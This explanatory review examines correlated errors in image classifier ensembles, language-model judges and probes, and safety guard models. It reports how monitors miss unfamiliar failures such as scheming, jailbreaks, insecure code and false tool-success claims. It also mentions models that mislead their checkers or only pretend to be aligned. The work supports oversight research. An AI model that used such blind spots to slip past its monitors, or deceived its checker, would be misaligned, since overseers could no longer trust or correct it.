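| Convolutional, ImageNet | 86.2% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 85.4% | 86.4% | 87.0% | 87.4% |

The second model, CLIP, helped a lot on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNet. Deng and colleagues found that a second model was more useful on datasets that could be classified accurately from its features. This probably explains part of the difference, since CLIP is very good at CIFAR-10's ten everyday classes but has less of an advantage over a classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand.

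They also found that models pretrained on the same data gave similar agreement scores, whatever their design, and recommend choosing extra models with different pretraining data. This fits the earlier evidence that training images affect shared errors more than architecture does.

None of these tests included objects from unknown classes, where the method could backfire. If both models place a photosphere among the jellyfish, their agreement would count in favour of the wrong label. The paper's theoretical argument shows that the classifier's error is small when the two sets of features match closely, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the second model's features lead to the right answer.

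### Mistakes that a whole ensemble makes

An easier way to get a second prediction is to train the same network several times from different random starts. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun did this on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) and examined the mistakes that the copies agreed on. For each test picture, they averaged the copies' probabilities and computed the entropy, which is zero if one class gets all the probability and highest if every class gets the same share. They averaged this entropy over training and called the result the confusion score.

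Most of the extra errors on new photo collections came from pictures with high confusion scores, so disagreement between models would have flagged many of them. The low-confusion errors had two main causes. Some pictures had the wrong official label, including many cars labelled as trucks. Others contained a feature typical of another class, so the networks labelled planes over the sea as ships, birds with spread wings against a blue sky as planes, and dogs with pointed ears as cats.

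Şimşek and colleagues point out that methods based on agreement can't separate these pictures from easy ones. They identified the causes by looking at examples and didn't count how many mistakes each cause explains. But the hummingbird feeders fit this pattern, since new copies of the model trained on the same photographs will learn the same misleading clue.

### Ensembles on ImageNet-O

The CIFAR-10 pictures all show known classes, but in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested ensembles on unfamiliar objects. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and showed them nine collections of unfamiliar images, including ImageNet-O.

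Their measure of disagreement was *mutual information*, the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities minus the average of their separate entropies. This table shows the calculation in bits for two networks and one picture.

| Network A | Network B | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jellyfish 100% | jellyfish 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half jellyfish, half lampshade | half jellyfish, half lampshade | 1 | 1 | 0 |
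| jellyfish 100% | lampshade 100% | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual information is high only if the networks are confident in different answers. It gives the same score to two networks that are sure of the same label and two that are equally unsure.

Disagreement among the networks was a poor detector on most of the collections. On iNaturalist plants, its FPR@95 was 90.1%, compared with 59.2% for the entropy of a single network. The networks were unsure about most unfamiliar pictures, so they could seldom disagree confidently. The ensemble was still useful when the researchers averaged a detection score over its members. With a score based on the raw class scores, the average FPR@95 over all nine collections fell from 47.7% for one network to 43.4% for five. The networks made different detection errors, and averaging cancelled some of them out.

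The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement performed best. Xia and Bouganis suggest this is because the pictures make each network confident, so differences between their answers show up clearly. If they are right, networks that are confident on these pictures often choose different labels, and comparing the labels would catch some errors that a confidence threshold misses.

This is the best hint so far about the missing label comparison on ImageNet-O, but the study doesn't report how often the labels matched, and the networks had learned only 200 classes. Combining the five networks' probabilities improved the entropy-based FPR@95 on ImageNet-O only modestly, from 80.2% to 77.5%.

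Testing mainly on ImageNet-O could therefore make disagreement look more useful than it usually is. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), for example, uses mutual information to score its ImageNet ensembles on ImageNet-O and one texture collection. Disagreement also did well on distorted images of known CIFAR classes in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023), where comparing the networks' full probabilities detected the distortions better than comparing their top labels or using confidence.

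### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, filter training data and watch for unsafe behaviour. Multiple-choice tests make it easy to measure whether two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using the published answers from two leaderboards.

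| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These figures become about 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for HuggingFace when rescaled so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. The models on the two leaderboards differ less in this respect than the raw percentages suggest.

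Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for both factors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Their measure extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the models' probabilities as well as their final choices.

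The trend might partly come from the tests. As models improve, they stop missing easy questions, so a larger share of their remaining "errors" may come from wrong answer keys or options that mislead everyone. That would make their errors more alike even if the models hadn't become more similar. Many of the models tested are from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation, so neither study shows whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models of late 2026.

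Shared errors can distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, that model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%), but one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked only 67% of the Llama model's free-text answers as correct, compared with 71% of the smaller Qwen model's. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found that all nine judges still gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with partial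 correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Using a judge from a different company therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models still give similar answers.

Forecasting gives a more dramatic figure, but it is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when they estimated the probability of 568 events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have identical errors even if they had never influenced each other, because the outcome is the same for both. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how hard the events were to predict.

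### Fifteen models and pairs of opposite claims

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied the formula for false agreement to language models that judge whether fixed claims are true. The study tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

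To get each model's verdict, the researchers asked it whether the claim was true and recorded the probability of "Yes". They also trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. A probe might show that a model represents a claim as false even though it answers "Yes".

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues avoided this by using complement pairs, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in which exactly one claim is true. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both accept both, they share an error. Researchers can count these shared errors without knowing which claim is true. The share of pairs in which they occur is the *consistency floor*, and the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

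The floor misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6% and the real rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, the models' answers are consistent, so without labels they look the same as correct ones.

The models tended to answer "Yes" too readily. At the usual threshold of 50%, two models' outputs both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that each model's outputs accepted as many claims as its probe. Two models' outputs then both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe.

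By the formula, most of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, but the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%, so the probes' errors were no more independent than those in the models' own answers. The probes were more accurate because the researchers trained them on labelled claims, while the models' own answers involved no such training.

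Better checkers' shared errors were also harder to detect. With the adjusted thresholds, the floor caught 30% to 78% of the false agreement between outputs, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% of the false agreement between probes. Training the probes on both claims in each pair made them more consistent, so their remaining errors were less likely to appear as contradictions.

### Why pairing model families barely helped

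People often recommend choosing a checker from a different model family. This table shows the study's results for that approach, averaged over all the pairs.

| Probe type | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

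(The two types of probe differ in how the researchers fitted them. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression.)

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both types, but false agreement fell slightly with one type and rose slightly with the other. This is partly because two of the families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average and could only appear in mixed pairs.

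Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the three larger families. False agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair with logistic probes. It still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size.

The small benefit follows from the formula. In the restricted comparison, mass-mean probes had an average error rate of about 21%, and mixing families lowered the correlation by about 0.07. For two checkers that each accept 21% of false claims, that drop in correlation would reduce false agreement by 0.07 × 0.21 × 0.79, or about 1.2 percentage points. Individual combinations of models and dataset varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would learn more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

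Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors on average. The tests also used short claims from fixed datasets. The researchers expect that errors could be more correlated when one model judges text written by another, but they didn't test this.

### Monitors and unfamiliar failures

The closest language-model counterpart to an unfamiliar photograph is a kind of misbehaviour absent from a safety monitor's training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, which flag unsafe conversations, on such misbehaviour. Commercial guards have been trained on huge collections of unsafe examples, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set that excluded seven types of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming, insecure code and lying about whether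 a software tool had worked.

Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. A guard based on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of the unsafe conversations that resembled its training data, but an average of only 38.8% across the seven new types. It caught 82.7% of the conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user and none of those with insecure code.

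Five guards together had an average detection rate of 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard. The researchers flagged a conversation if the highest of the five scores crossed a threshold set to keep false alarms at 1%. Feng and colleagues found that the five guards' outputs were highly correlated, so the extra four added almost no new information.

Adding two detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is raised the average to 45.7%. One used *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The other, the Mahalanobis detector that *In or Out?* applied to images, measured how far a guard's internal features were from those of safe training conversations. With this kind of help, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard matched or beat an unaided one with about 20 times as many parameters.

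The combined monitor also flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations in Swahili, whereas the single guard flagged none. Image detectors make a similar mistake when they react to a new style instead of a new object. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data of the version using only the Mahalanobis detector reduced its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, and it still caught 44.8% of the new failures. To fix false alarms this way, an overseer would have to discover each kind of harmless but unfamiliar input and add examples of it.

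### What carries over from image classifiers

Researchers have measured some of the same problems in both classifiers and language models. Separately trained classifiers fail on the same pictures of known classes more often than chance would predict, and separately trained language models do the same on multiple-choice questions. Copies of one model trained on the same data also offer limited protection, as the CIFAR-10 ensembles and the five guards showed. The evidence that models give the same wrong answer is more direct for language models, because Kim and colleagues compared wrong answers across thousands of questions, while most studies of unaltered photographs recorded only whether the label was right.

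The parallel with ImageNet-O is much looser. A classifier shown a photosphere has no correct label to choose, but a model judging a false claim can answer "No", and a guard can flag a new kind of misbehaviour. A low detection rate on unfamiliar failures also doesn't show that several independently developed guards would all confidently judge the conversations safe.

The idea that language models share errors because of shortcuts in their training data is also partly an analogy with image classifiers. Researchers traced "hummingbird" labels to feeders in particular training photographs, but none of these language-model studies traced shared mistakes to particular training data. The studies also didn't measure how well one model supervises another during long tasks, or what happens if the supervised model tries to mislead its checker.

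*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) extends the argument from models to safety techniques. Suppose a developer uses ten safeguards and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

One paper compared seven techniques for training AI systems to behave safely against seven conditions that could make them fail, to see where failures might overlap. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings and using a weaker model to train a stronger one had most of their weaknesses in common. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable if a system generalised from its safety training in dangerous ways.

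Two less similar techniques complemented each other better. Debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, might expose a system that only pretends to be aligned, while editing a model's internal representations doesn't depend on a judge's ability to evaluate answers. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning about how each technique works and call their analysis exploratory. Their table is useful for deciding which combinations to test, but it contains no measured failure rates, so a developer can't use it to choose a value of ρ for the formula.

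### More accurate checkers and more different ones

The table compares the value of accuracy and diversity by using the formula to calculate how different checkers would perform with a hypothetical model that accepts 21% of false claims.

| Checker | Checker's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21% | 0.36 | 10.4% | 51% |
| More different | 21% | 0.26 | 8.7% | 58% |
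| More accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.5% | 69% |
| More accurate but more similar | 10% | 0.60 | 9.4% | 55% |

Halving the checker's error rate helps more than lowering the correlation by 0.10, which is how much mixing families lowered it with mass-mean probes. Even if all of the more accurate checker's mistakes coincided with the model's, both would be wrong on only 10% of false claims, slightly fewer than at the starting point.

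The last row is still a warning, since more accurate language models tend to make more similar errors. This can remove most of the benefit of a better checker. Accuracy on familiar tests is also a poor guide to performance in new situations, since the guard caught 90.8% of familiar failures but no insecure code.

Diversity is more promising if developers can create it deliberately instead of just choosing a model from another company. The image results suggest starting with different training data. Another approach is to train the members of an ensemble to disagree. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on a method that trains every network to fit the labelled training images, with an extra loss term that rewards different predictions on a separate set of unlabelled, unfamiliar images. The paper proposes a way to do this without the separate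 set.

Two networks trained to disagree on textures and sketches may still agree on a photosphere, much as an "anything else" class covers only things that resemble its examples. If the disagreement comes from making one checker worse, the overseer also has to review more cases in which the better checker was right.

### Signals other than agreement

Confidence can help find errors when two models agree. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by the smaller of the two probes' distances from the decision boundary, least certain first. The ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. With mass-mean probes, 23.2% of the top tenth were false, compared with 10.2% of all the accepted claims. A reviewer with time to check only that tenth would therefore find more than twice as many shared errors as by checking the same number of agreed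 claims at random.

The researchers also trained a detector to recognise false agreement. It reached an AUROC of 82% with mass-mean probes on the datasets it was trained on, but only about 64% on new datasets, where the simple confidence ranking did better. Using the better single model's activations worked slightly better than using both models' activations together, so the useful information was about each model's own uncertainty, not a special pattern in their agreement.

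An overseer could combine these signals by having a person review the disagreements first and then, if time remains, the least certain agreements. Contradiction checks would catch some further errors wherever someone can write reliable complement pairs. The pairs need checking too, because a badly written pair in which both claims are true would produce false evidence of an error.

None of these checks would catch the error if both networks were 99% sure that a photosphere is a jellyfish. Only another signal, such as unusual internal features, could send the picture to a person automatically. But even with both unusualness detectors added, the 9-billion-parameter guard in the monitor results caught only 0.6% of the insecure-code conversations.
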